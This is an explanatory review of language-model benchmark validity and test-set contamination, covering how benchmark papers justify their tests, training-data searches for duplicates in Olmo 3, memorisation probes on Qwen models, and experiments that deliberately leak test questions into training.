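The weakest objection to benchmarks is that they are finite. Pollsters can learn about a whole country from a finite sample because they know which population they are sampling. But nobody has a comparable list of everything that counts as language understanding or reasoning. Without one, 57 subjects picked for convenience represent the whole no better than eight tasks do, and a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of performance on an arbitrary mixture of tasks.

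Arbitrary task selection is easier to fix. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) starts from a list of specific cognitive abilities and sets out well-scoped tasks for each, which testers can supplement with the best tests available at the time. Raji and colleagues wanted tasks chosen systematically or from a theory of the abilities being tested, and this approach largely provides them. However, a list drawn up for people may not suit machines. Chollet had already advised against using psychologists' classifications of human abilities as a strict template for AI.

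Averaging remains a problem for any suite that reports a single number. Raji and colleagues cite Kiri Wagstaff, a machine learning researcher, who observed that 80% accuracy may be enough for classifying irises, but someone deciding whether to eat a wild mushroom would want perhaps 99%. An average gives a point on either test the same weight. Publishing the separate scores avoids this but makes ranking less convenient.

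A suite can also supply evidence that no single test can. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two ideas from psychology to groups of benchmarks. If MATH, AIME and FrontierMath all measure mathematical reasoning, models' scores on them should correlate with one another (convergent validity) and correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). Raji and colleagues' argument still refutes the claim that a collection of tasks is general because it is large, but it is weaker against a suite whose designers say in advance which abilities the tests measure and then check whether the scores correlate as expected.

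### How benchmark papers justify their tests

Bean and colleagues examined how often researchers make such checks. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by GPT-4o mini reduced them to 522. A team of 29 experts read these and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The experts answered 21 questions about each paper, covering what the benchmark was meant to measure, the tasks, the scoring and the claims. Two people reviewed a random sample of 46 papers. Their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so the percentages below are approximate.

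| What the reviewers recorded | Share |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability or behaviour to be measured | 78.2% |
| Definition contested (among papers that gave one) | 47.8% |
| Offered evidence that the test measures its target | 53.4% |
| Compared results with other benchmarks of similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Together, the first two rows imply that only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Reasoning, the target of 18.5% of the benchmarks, clearly has several competing definitions. The figure for statistics is perhaps the most worrying, because error bars are easy to add and about 374 of the 445 papers left them out. However, the review excluded tests that companies release without publishing at these conferences. It also records what papers reported, and a test can be valid even if its makers never argued that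 it was.

The eight recommendations follow the life of a benchmark. Its makers should:

- define what they want to measure
- keep other skills, such as following a strict output format, from affecting the score
- choose questions that represent the whole task
- acknowledge the limits of any reused data
- prepare for contamination, for instance by holding some questions back
- use statistics to compare models
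- analyse the errors that models make
- justify the claim that the test measures its target

Bean and colleagues applied this list to GSM8K and judged it generally valid as a measure of performance on school mathematics. They would have added reworded questions, a set of problems kept secret and an analysis of errors. They also think contamination has probably contributed to the rise in scores. They were more doubtful about treating success on "math problems" as evidence of "logical reasoning", a step that GSM8K's creators had left largely unexplained.

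### Exams written for people

About 38% of the benchmarks in the review drew on human exams or other existing material. Exam questions are attractive because experts have already checked them and human scores are available for comparison. But an exam that is valid for people can be invalid for a machine, because what examiners infer from a score depends on what they know about the candidates. Chollet gives the example of chess, which nobody is born knowing, so a person who plays it well must have used general abilities to learn it. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, played better than any person, but neither the program nor the knowledge gained in building it was useful for much beyond similar board games.

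Recall and practice cause the same problem in written exams. Pupils also practise on past papers, but on a much smaller scale. A pupil who worked through 20 examples a day would need 82 years to finish the roughly 600,000 mathematics examples that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave every model. Letting human candidates use reference books would make the comparison fairer on questions of fact, such as the name of a fallacy, but it would not reduce the difference in practice.

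Exams also don't test for weaknesses that people rarely have. Bean and colleagues note that an examiner is unlikely to ask the same question in several wordings, but small changes in wording are known to affect language models' answers. A model can therefore pass an exam without facing the questions most likely to reveal its weaknesses.

An exam score can show that a model outscored most candidates, but it doesn't establish that the model could do the job those candidates are training for. Any evidence linking exam scores to job performance comes from people, so researchers would have to test whether the scores also predict how well models do the work.

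The statistical tools for validating human tests do not transfer easily either, since they rely on large populations of test-takers. Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, developed a method that does not need a large population. It models how the features of each task interact with a system's abilities to produce success or failure, then infers the abilities from the results. They tried it on 68 entrants to the AnimalAI Olympics, a competition for artificial agents, and on 30 synthetic agents in tests of object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight. For GSM8K, the relevant features might be the number of steps, the size of the numbers and how often a problem appears online. If a model's accuracy depended mostly on this last feature, recall would be the likely explanation for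 its score, even if the score matched that of a good pupil.

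## Searches for test questions in training data and in model memory

A developer can search a model's training data to find how often a test question appears in it. Outsiders can do this only for the few models whose data are public. For other models, they have to prompt the model and infer from its output what the data contained.

### Filters that match wording

Most developers still search by wording, as OpenAI did for GPT-3. They drop training documents that share too many n-grams, which are runs of words or tokens, with a test question. A filter that uses short runs also removes documents that merely share a stock phrase with the test, while one that uses long runs misses copies with small changes. Across nine model releases, Spiesberger and colleagues found run lengths from 10 to 20 words or tokens. Only the report on Gemini 2.5 mentioned comparing meaning as well, and it gave no details.

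Anthropic gave one of the fuller accounts of removing test questions from training data in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a technical report published with the model in November 2025. The company removed documents that contained five or more exact question-and-answer pairs from a test. For longer test items, it removed documents with more than 40% overlap in 20-token runs. It also removed documents that contained a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that benchmark makers put in their files so that developers can find and exclude them. Canary strings do not always work, however. According to *reasons to care about canary strings*, a LessWrong forum post, both Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro can reproduce the string from BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks. Some documents with the string therefore got into the training data, though these may have been blog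 posts about testing rather than the test itself.

A paraphrase can share almost no wording with the original. In one problem, Jack has a 12-inch-thick stack of six books, with 80 pages to the inch, and the solver must find the average number of pages per book. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (Lan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives a paraphrase in which Maria owns a pile of tomes with the same measurements. The two versions never share more than two words in a row, but the answer to both is 160.

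Anthropic found that rephrased questions from the AIME mathematics competition had survived all the filters on its training data, along with official solutions and model-written answers. One of Claude's replies suggested that the data contained such material. The problem asked for the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator, and the model's working ended with 27,903 + 32,768. That makes 60,671, but the model wrote the correct answer, 237, which it can hardly have got from its working.

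### A search of Olmo 3's training data

To find paraphrases, a search has to compare meanings. Spiesberger and colleagues did this for Olmo 3, using a 1% sample of its pretraining data and all the post-training data for its Instruct version, about 260 GB of text. An embedding model turned each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The researchers did the same for each test question and measured the angle between the vectors:

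$$\text{cosine similarity} = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

The result is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Two passages with high similarity may only share a topic, so a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then judged whether the closest matches were semantic duplicates. For each programming problem, it checked 100 matches from each of five training data sets. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, rechecked the pairs that Flash flagged.

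A test problem and its duplicate in the training data can be worded very differently. For example, one MBPP problem gives a string of 0s and 1s and asks for the largest amount by which the 0s outnumber the 1s in any unbroken stretch of it. The training data contained a problem that asked for the largest sum of any unbroken stretch of a list of numbers. If each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, the test problem becomes a special case of the training problem, and the same short algorithm solves both. The string 1100010 becomes −1, −1, 1, 1, 1, −1, 1, and the largest sum is 3.

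Whether this should count as contamination is debatable. Someone who knows the training problem still has to notice that 0s and 1s can stand for +1 and −1, and noticing this is arguably part of what the test is for. The question matters because different problems solved by the same algorithm made up 63% of the confirmed duplicates for CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems, and 43% of a sample of those for MBPP.

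| Benchmark | Content | What the search found |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Short Python programs | Semantic duplicates of every problem |
| CodeForces | Competition programming | Semantic duplicates of 75.9% of problems |
| ZebraLogic | Logic-grid puzzles | Verbatim copies of at least 49.5% of the test |
| MuSR | Murder mysteries | No duplicates |

The ZebraLogic copies were in the reinforcement learning data, although the Allen Institute for AI had reported Olmo 3's score on that test. Word matching should catch verbatim copies, so the institute presumably misapplied its filter. It has since corrected the error. The model's published score was 18% after supervised fine-tuning, 28.4% after preference optimisation and 32.9% after reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues found no copies in the preference data, so they attribute the first rise to better reasoning. They think the last 4.5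 points probably came from training on the test, though reinforcement learning might have raised the score anyway.

The best of the published filters they tried, the check used for GPT-4, which looks for matching strings of 50 characters, removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates. These rates probably understate how well filters work on raw data. The institute had already filtered its data, so the search may have found mainly duplicates that word matching misses.

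The reliability of the search depends on the judge's accuracy. The researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand and compared the judge's answers with their own. The judge identified at least 96% of the pairs in which both items posed the same task. When the test problem was only a special case of the training problem, it missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs and 17% of the MBPP pairs. It also wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates.

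The researchers conclude that their figures are lower bounds. That seems right for MBPP, where 40% of the close matches they sampled were duplicates, far more than false alarms could explain. The CodeForces figure is less certain. The judge had about 500 chances per problem to find at least one duplicate, or some 234,000 over the 468 problems, and the researchers confirmed 1,150 pairs. A false-alarm rate of half a percent would produce about as many. Gemini 3 Pro's recheck should have removed many false alarms, and duplicates were much more common among the most similar pairs, as expected if they were real. But 190 hand-labelled pairs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of half a percent.

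Nobody outside the companies can run the same search for Claude, GPT or Gemini, so these results don't suggest that Olmo 3 is unusually contaminated. Leading developers' data sets are probably larger, and developers now often add machine-written rewordings of existing text, so duplicates may well be more common in those data sets. The researchers point out that blaming Olmo for what they found would discourage other developers from publishing their data. The search doesn't measure how much the duplicates raise scores, which the researchers tested separately by fine-tuning.

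### Probes for models with closed data

If a model's training data are secret, testers can look for signs of memory in its behaviour. The simplest sign is the probability the model gives to a test question, on the assumption that training on a text makes it more probable. Predictable sentences are probable anyway, so testers compare each question with reworded versions of itself. In one such method, a question is suspect if the model gives it a higher probability than over nine in ten of its rewordings, and the benchmark counts as contaminated if more than 85% of its questions are suspect. Lan and colleagues tried this on Qwen2.5-Math with questions from the training portions of GSM8K and MATH, which its developers had disclosed using. Only 42% of the GSM8K questions and 73% of the MATH questions were suspect, so the method missed the known contamination in both cases. On paraphrased questions,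 the shares fell to 6% and 19%.

Testers can also cut a question off partway and see whether the model completes it word for word. This assumes that the missing words are hard to guess and that the model memorised the published wording. This probe needs only the model's output, while the first needs its probabilities, which companies often withhold. Both probes are equally weak against paraphrases. When Lan and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math the first 40% of each question and took the best of 16 completions, the overlap with the real ending, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.55 for GSM8K's own wording and 0.21 for paraphrases.

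*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) describes a probe that uses the order of the questions in a benchmark's file, which is usually arbitrary. A model that wasn't trained on the file should therefore assign the published order no higher probability than a shuffled one. Testers compute the probability the model assigns to the whole file in its published order and in, say, 999 random orders. Without exposure to the file, the published order would have the highest probability only 1 time in 1,000. So testers know the false-alarm rate in advance, which is a clear advantage over the other two probes.

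However, the probe is valid only if the order of the questions is arbitrary, so it doesn't suit a test sorted by difficulty. It also works only if the training data contained many of the questions in their published order, so it would miss copies scattered across forums and papers. *MEGAVERSE* (2023), a comparison of models across many languages, used the probe with a threshold of 0.001. The probe flagged tests such as XCOPA and XQUAD in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral, but none in the base version of Gemma.

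### Qwen2.5 and the random rewards

The best-known result from a completion probe concerns Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which did unusually well on mathematics tests. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen models the opening of each question to complete. In one MATH-500 problem, the task is to find how many whole numbers *n* above 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect *n*th power. Given only the first 40% of the question, which ends before 2²⁴ appears, Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest exactly, followed by a solution and the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, produced a different question about divisors.

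The table shows the results when models were given the first 60% of each question. AMC, like AIME, is a mathematics competition. LiveMathBench is a set of problems from May 2025, after Qwen2.5's release.

| Test | Exact completion, Llama 3.1-8B | Exact completion, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Correct answer from 60% of the question, Qwen | Correct answer from the full question, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 3.8% | 54.6% | 53.6% | 72.2% |
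| AMC | 0% | 42.2% | 43.4% | 53.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 0% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| LiveMathBench | 0% | 0% | 2.0% | 7.0% |

On AIME 2024, Qwen did as well with 60% of each question as with all of it, but it answered only four of the 30 questions correctly in each case. LiveMathBench is harder than MATH-500, so the fall in correct answers proves little by itself. The fall in exact completions is much stronger evidence, because completing a question word for word takes no mathematics. Llama's low rate on MATH-500 also shows that the missing words were hard to guess.

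Llama is a less fair comparison for the answers, because the untuned version in the table correctly answered only 1.6% of MATH-500 questions even when given them in full. Meta's instruction-tuned version correctly answered 43.6% when given the full questions and 15.0% when given only the first 60% of each. The right baseline for Qwen's 53.6% is therefore nearer 15% than the untuned version's 2.4%. The gap is still far too large for lucky guesses to explain.

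These findings bear on other researchers' report that Qwen2.5's mathematics scores rose even when reinforcement learning rewarded its answers at random. Such rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so it was hard to see how a model could learn to reason from them. Wu and colleagues reproduced the effect on MATH-500 with rewards that depended on a coin toss, but Llama gained little or got worse.

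The prompt format explains part of the effect. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 72.2% on plain questions but only 50.6% when the question came in a chat template, the standard markers that surround a user's message. Training with random rewards mostly raised the score with the template back to the score without it.

To test the rest, Wu and colleagues needed problems that no model could have memorised. They wrote a program that builds random arithmetic expressions of 1 to 20 steps from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. Qwen's accuracy declined as the expressions got longer, as one would expect of a model that was calculating. The researchers then trained it on 700 problems of five or ten steps and held back 300 for testing. Since the answers have many decimal places, they gave partial credit. If *a* is the model's answer, *b* the correct one and *ε* a tiny number that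 prevents division by zero, the reward is

$$r = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\min(|a-b|,\,1) - \tfrac{1}{2}\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\varepsilon},\,1\right)$$

If the correct answer is 100, a reply of 100.5 earns 1 − 0.25 − 0.0025, or about 0.75. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and beat the best of 16 attempts by the original model. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought no reliable gain. With inverted rewards, which favoured wrong answers, performance collapsed.

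Wu and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to a safety limit in the training algorithm, which restricts how far one update can move a token's probability, here to 20% in either direction. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and the random pushes up and down roughly cancel. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach. The algorithm then never corrects the token downwards, and on balance its probability rises. Random rewards therefore strengthen whatever the model was already confident about, which on MATH-500 included memorised answers.

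After this, the claim that random rewards improve reasoning looks weak, but the ordinary case for correct rewards still stands. The evidence that memorisation explains the whole effect is weaker. A model can also be confident because it has mastered a step, and random rewards would strengthen that confidence too. Wu and colleagues reject another explanation, that random rewards bring out useful habits Qwen already had, such as writing code as it reasons. Those habits might help with competition problems but not with sums with many decimal places, so newly written competition problems would have been a better test than arithmetic. Under either explanation, Wu and colleagues are right to recommend clean benchmarks and more than one family of models for anyone who studies reinforcement learning.

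### Memories that later training hides

Wu and colleagues also tested Qwen's next generation, Qwen3, and the results depended on the stage of training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, the base version of Qwen3-14B completed 43.6% of the questions exactly, while the post-trained version completed 7.4%. Someone who tested only the post-trained version would have found little sign of exposure to the questions, although it was built from the same base model.

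In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on half the questions in a test and checked whether ten detection methods could tell that half from the other. Some methods could at first, but all of them did worse after the models had further training on reasoning, even though most of the inflation in the scores remained. When the last stage of training gave the test questions and worked solutions to a model that could already reason well, nearly all the methods did about as well as guessing. The model had also become more confident about unseen questions of the same kind, so there was little difference left to detect. A developer could therefore train on a test, on purpose or by accident, and leave little evidence for outsiders to find.

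Lan and colleagues propose a different test, in which the model must answer immediately, without showing its working. A model can recall a solution as well as an answer, so written working can hide the fact that the answer came from memory. With an open model, the researchers begin the reply with words that introduce a final answer. With a closed model, they can only tell it not to show any working, and such instructions may become less reliable as companies train models to reason by default.

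A capable model may solve an easy problem without written steps, so each question also needs a matched one with new numbers. The match for the question about Jack's books has a 15-inch stack of five notebooks with 90 pages to the inch, and the answer is 270. Without written steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 45.8% of the GSM8K training questions right but 33.4% of the matched ones. It still got 42.0% right when the questions were reworded with the same numbers, so paraphrasing affects this probe much less than the others. On GSM1K, the new problems that Zhang and colleagues commissioned, the model scored 23.5% on the original questions and 22.0% on the matched ones, which is no clear difference.

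When the models could write out their working as usual, they did equally well on the original questions and the matched ones. They had memorised the shortcut, but it doesn't seem to have raised their normal score, because they could solve the problems without it. Finding contamination therefore doesn't prove that a score is inflated.

### What a negative result is worth

Lan and colleagues turn the gap between original and matched questions into a "contamination confidence" *C*. They start from *p*, the probability of a gap at least that large if there were no contamination, and compute

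$$B = \frac{1}{-e\,p\ln p}, \qquad C = \frac{B}{B+1} \qquad \text{for } p < 1/e$$

*B* is the largest factor by which the data could favour contamination over its absence, so *C* is closer to an upper limit than to a probability. A *p* of 0.05 gives a *B* of about 2.5 and a *C* of 0.71. When there is no gap, *C* is 0.5, the even chance that the method assumed at the start, so by design the score can never be evidence that a benchmark is uncontaminated.

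A negative result is evidence against contamination, but its strength depends on how often the probe catches real contamination. Suppose a test has a 50% chance of having been in the training data, and the probe wrongly flags 1% of clean tests. A negative result then lowers the chance of contamination to about 9% if the probe catches 90% of contaminated tests, but only to about 41% if it catches 30%. For reasoning models whose developers trained on a test late in the process, Wang and colleagues' results suggest that most probes would hardly change the odds.

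A search of open data gives better grounds for confidence, but it too has limits. Spiesberger and colleagues found no duplicates of MuSR, but they searched only 1% of the pretraining data. If the full data contained 10 copies of a problem at random places, the sample would miss all of them 90% of the time. The chance of missing every copy would be 37% with 100 copies and about 5% with 300. The search therefore makes hundreds of copies of any one MuSR problem unlikely, but it is only weak evidence against ten. The result for the post-training data is firmer because the researchers searched all of it.

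## Experiments that add test questions to training on purpose

Researchers can measure how much leaked test questions raise a model's score by training two copies of the model, adding the questions to only one copy's training data, and comparing the scores. Finding a test question in a finished model's training data doesn't show how much it raised the score, because nobody can observe what that model would have scored without it.

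The effect depends on what the model can already do. If *r* is again the share of new problems it would solve and *m* the share of test answers it can recall, the leak adds

$$m + (1-m)\,r - r = m(1-r)$$

A model that recalls a tenth of the answers gains 5 points if it can solve half of all new problems, but only 0.3 points if it can solve 97% of them.

### Training on a reworded test

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, ran an early and extreme version of this experiment. A language model such as GPT-4 reworded each test question until a contamination filter could no longer match it to the original. In one GSM8K problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. In the reworded version the ducks "produce" the eggs and Janet "consumes" three of them,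 but the numbers and the answer, $18, are the same. The researchers trained open models from Meta on the reworded tests, then tested them on the original questions. HumanEval, the third test in the table, asks for short Python functions.

| Test | Model | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama 2 13B | 28.7% | 95.3% |
| MMLU | Llama 2 13B | 54.8% | 85.9% |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0% | 81.1% |

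GPT-4 scored 67.0% on HumanEval at the time. Even training on a Chinese translation of MMLU raised the larger Llama model's score to 80.9%. A developer who checks for leaks only by matching words could miss one large enough to lift a weak model to the top of a leaderboard.

However, the models' exposure to the test was far greater than in any accidental leak. The fine-tuning data consisted of the reworded test, and for MMLU the models went through it 16 times. Every scored question had a reworded version in the training data, so the experiment couldn't show whether the models had memorised answers or had become better at that type of question.

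### Training on half a benchmark

To separate these possibilities, Spiesberger and colleagues split each benchmark randomly into two halves. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half (the seen half), then tested it on the original questions from both halves and on a control benchmark. Memorised answers should raise scores only on the seen half. Shallow generalisation should raise scores on both halves but not on the control, and a gain in the underlying ability should raise scores on all three.

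Claude Opus 4.5 wrote worked solutions for the training items. The researchers fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, called an adapter, and leaves the model's original parameters fixed. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Benchmark (control) | Training items | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (TrueDetective) | Exact copies | +21.9 | +21.3 | −0.6 |
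| | Most dissimilar semantic duplicates | +21.5 | +21.9 | +1.5 |
| ZebraLogic (ARC-Challenge) | Exact copies | +11.5 | +6.5 | −0.6 |
| | Paraphrases | +2.3 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| | Shuffled, substituted and paraphrased | −8.9 | −8.5 | +0.3 |
| MBPP (HumanEval) | Exact copies | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 |
| | Semantic duplicates | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 |

On MuSR's murder mysteries, even training on exact copies raised accuracy on the unseen half of the questions as much as on the seen half, which memorised answers can't explain. Reading about similar topics doesn't explain the gain either, because accuracy hardly changed when the researchers trained the model on the non-duplicate texts in Olmo's data whose embeddings were closest to the MuSR questions. Olmo seems to have learned how to solve this kind of mystery, probably with help from the worked solutions, since a better teacher model produced larger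 gains.

The evidence that this skill was narrow is much weaker. Olmo scored 28.3% on TrueDetective before the extra training, and random guessing would score about 24%. A model can get much better at mysteries and still fail ones that are far too hard for it. The scores also have standard errors of about 3.3 points, so if the two runs are treated as independent, a real gain of up to about 9 points could go unnoticed.

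The other two benchmarks fit the pattern less well. On ZebraLogic, training on semantic duplicates barely helped, and the most heavily altered ones made performance worse. Spiesberger and colleagues tentatively suggest that the combined changes made the puzzles and their solutions too different from those in the test. Olmo had also already trained on about half of ZebraLogic, including many of the puzzles counted as "unseen". The control, ARC-Challenge, consists of science questions, so it is a poor measure of skill at logic puzzles.

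On MBPP, training on exact copies helped mainly on the seen half, as memorisation would predict. Training on semantic duplicates raised scores on the HumanEval control by more than on either half of MBPP, the opposite of what shallow generalisation would predict. The HumanEval gain is about 2.2 standard errors, so luck may account for part of it, but there is no evidence in the data that the improvement was confined to MBPP. Practice on the duplicates may have made the model better at short Python problems in general.

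### A more realistic dose

Spiesberger and colleagues then mixed the duplicates into ordinary training data. In their search of Olmo 3's data, about 40% of the closest 0.1% of matches to an MBPP problem were duplicates, which is about 4 duplicates of each problem per 10,000 training examples. To match that rate, they replaced 500 of 10,000 clean fine-tuning examples with four semantic duplicates of each of the 125 seen MuSR questions. They trained one copy of each model on this mixture and another on the clean set alone. The table shows the contaminated copy's score minus the clean copy's, in points, after ten passes through the data.

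| Model | Seen half | Unseen half |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | +16.9 | +11.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | +13.2 | +9.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | +15.3 | +11.4 |

Ordinary fine-tuning alone raised Qwen3's score on the unseen half by 7.8 points. Without a clean copy for comparison, the researchers would have attributed that gain to contamination too.

The Olmo result is the least secure, and it is less steady than the Qwen results. After five passes the two copies did equally well on unseen questions. A gap appeared later, partly because the clean copy fell from 57.4% to 51.0%. The contaminated copy's later score was only about 5 points above the clean copy's earlier one.

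The dose of duplicates may also have been unrealistic. The rate comes from MBPP, whose tasks are like those programmers write every day, while the search found no duplicates of MuSR. Since all 125 seen questions had duplicates, MuSR puzzles made up 5% of the training examples. The experiment is therefore better evidence about tests of common tasks than about MuSR itself. Olmo's score on TrueDetective stayed flat, but the contaminated Qwen3 improved modestly on it, so some of the gain may have transferred.

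### Solutions that a model must write out

Memorisation is easier to isolate in small models that can't do the mathematics at all. For *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters from scratch, with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set in the pretraining data. Accuracy stayed near the baseline with up to about 10 copies, then jumped towards the maximum at around 100.

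When the researchers then reworded the problems or changed their numbers, accuracy fell to between 0% and 0.04%, regardless of the model's size or how many copies of the problems were in its training data. Unlike the Llama models that trained on reworded questions, these models had only memorized the text.

A hundred copies of the test set are a large share of the training data for models this small. The test set has about 1.4 million tokens, and the largest model trained on about 6.9 billion, so 100 copies made up 2% of its data. Reaching the same share of Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion training tokens would take about 84,000 copies.

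A model that picks an option letter needs to recall only one token, but a written solution may run to hundreds, and one wrong token can cause further errors. If each token has a 99% chance of matching the memorised text, the model reproduces a 100-token solution exactly 37% of the time and a 400-token solution less than 2% of the time. The chance of a match depends on temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks a token other than the most probable one, which it never does at temperature 0. With 316 copies in the data, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the largest model's accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400. At low contamination, the same change only halved the score. Testers could therefore rerun a test at a higher temperature as an easy check for recall, though nobody has shown that this works on large models.

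Contamination affected the models' probabilities well before it affected their scores. Schaeffer and colleagues measured the loss on the test solutions, which is lower when the model gives the correct text a higher probability. For each number of copies *R*, they fitted the curve

$$L(C, R) = E(R) + C_0(R)\,C^{-\alpha(R)}$$

where *C* is the computation spent on pretraining. The second term shrinks as *C* grows, so *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation. It was 3.594 with no copies and 0.035 with 316. With a single copy, almost every model already had a loss below 3.594, which no amount of clean training should achieve if the curve holds. Yet a single copy left accuracy at the baseline. Probes that look at probabilities may therefore detect leaks that are too small to change a score.

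### Facts that no model could work out

With MATH or MuSR, a model might have found the answer without the leak. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) removed that possibility by making the correct answers arbitrary. In one type of task, a Python function keeps the records whose value is at least a certain threshold, and a private registry specifies whether the threshold for that task is 3, 5, 7 or 9. The question doesn't reveal the threshold, so a model without access to the registry has only a 25% chance of guessing it.

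Singh created 2,048 such tasks, half in Python and half in the database language SQL, and split each set in half. Singh then trained one adapter on the registry entries for the first half and another on those for the second. Each task therefore has a score from an adapter trained on its entry and one from an adapter that wasn't, so differences in difficulty cancel out. Both adapters had the same amount of training.

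Training on the entries raised Mistral 7B's scores by 3.2 points in SQL and 7.2 in Python, and Gemma 4 31B's by 10.7 points in SQL and 4.3 in Python. All four confidence intervals excluded zero. The gains were about as large when the tasks were reworded, and were between 2.8 and 5.6 points when the database or data fields were renamed.

This is probably the clearest proof that exposure can cause a higher score, but it is little evidence of how much leaks inflate reasoning benchmarks. The tasks test only recall of a fact, and the size of the effect depends on Singh's settings. Although each entry appeared 64 times in training, the best result was 35.7% correct. Singh presents the figures as effects of this training setup, not as estimates for leaks on the web.

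### What later training does to an early leak

Models go through much more training after pretraining, and leaked test questions that seem harmless at one stage can affect scores at the next. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued pretraining Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens. In the contaminated runs, the first 2 billion tokens included five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test sets. Scores jumped when the models were trained on the test questions, but by the end of the 25 billion tokens the contaminated models scored little or no higher than clean ones.

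The researchers then post-trained both sets of models on clean data from the benchmarks' training portions, and the lead returned. It was above 2 points in nearly every case and reached 4 points in one of the smallest models. Someone comparing only the pretrained models would have concluded that the leak had no effect.

The method of post-training also mattered. After supervised fine-tuning, the contaminated models led only on the tests that had leaked. After reinforcement learning, they also had a smaller lead on two control benchmarks, HumanEval and GSMPlus. To see how this changed with size, the researchers calculated

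$$d = \Delta_{\text{GSM8K}} - \Delta_{\text{GSMPlus}}$$

where each Δ is the contaminated model's score minus the clean model's. A large *d* means that the gain was mostly confined to the leaked test. It grew with model size after supervised fine-tuning, but shrank after reinforcement learning and even became negative.

These differences are small relative to the noise. With 1,319 questions, chance alone could produce a gap of nearly 4 points between two models that score around 60%, and the researchers' error bars leave out variation between training runs. The case depends on similar results across several models. GSMPlus is also an awkward control because it consists of edited GSM8K problems. A model that remembered the originals might do better on the edited versions without getting better at mathematics in general. HumanEval doesn't have this problem, so its result is more persuasive.

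Schaeffer and colleagues found that fine-tuning can also reduce the effect of leaked test questions. When they fine-tuned their small models on MATH's training problems, loss on the test fell for models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of it and rose for those that had seen more. The heavily contaminated models were learning to handle new problems while forgetting the solutions they had stored. Kocyigit and Yildirim used five copies, which is below that threshold, but the two studies measured different things on very different models, so 10 copies may not be a general turning point.

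### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied practice on a test's type of question, which they call training on the test task. In their comparison of 56 models, they fitted an equation for accuracy *A*:

$$A = \alpha \max(0,\ \log C - c) + \theta N + g$$

Here *C* is pretraining compute, *c* is the point at which models begin to beat guessing, and *g* is the score from guessing. *N* is 1 for models from after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the newer models' lead at equal compute. Besides the 19-point lead on GSM8K, they found a 7-point lead on MMLU. After they fine-tuned every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, the MMLU lead vanished as well, because older models improved a great deal and newer ones only a little.

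After the practice, being newer no longer gave a model an advantage, but models with more pretraining compute still scored higher. The result therefore doesn't mean that language models stopped improving.

The strongest evidence that practice mattered more than leaked answers comes from a change of format. Testers usually score ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, without listing the options, by checking which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. In this format, newer models had no clear lead over older ones. When the researchers listed the options and asked for a letter, as MMLU does, newer models led by about as much as they did on MMLU. The questions and answers were the same in both formats, so memorised answers should have helped in both. The lead on MMLU also disappeared when the researchers stopped listing its options.

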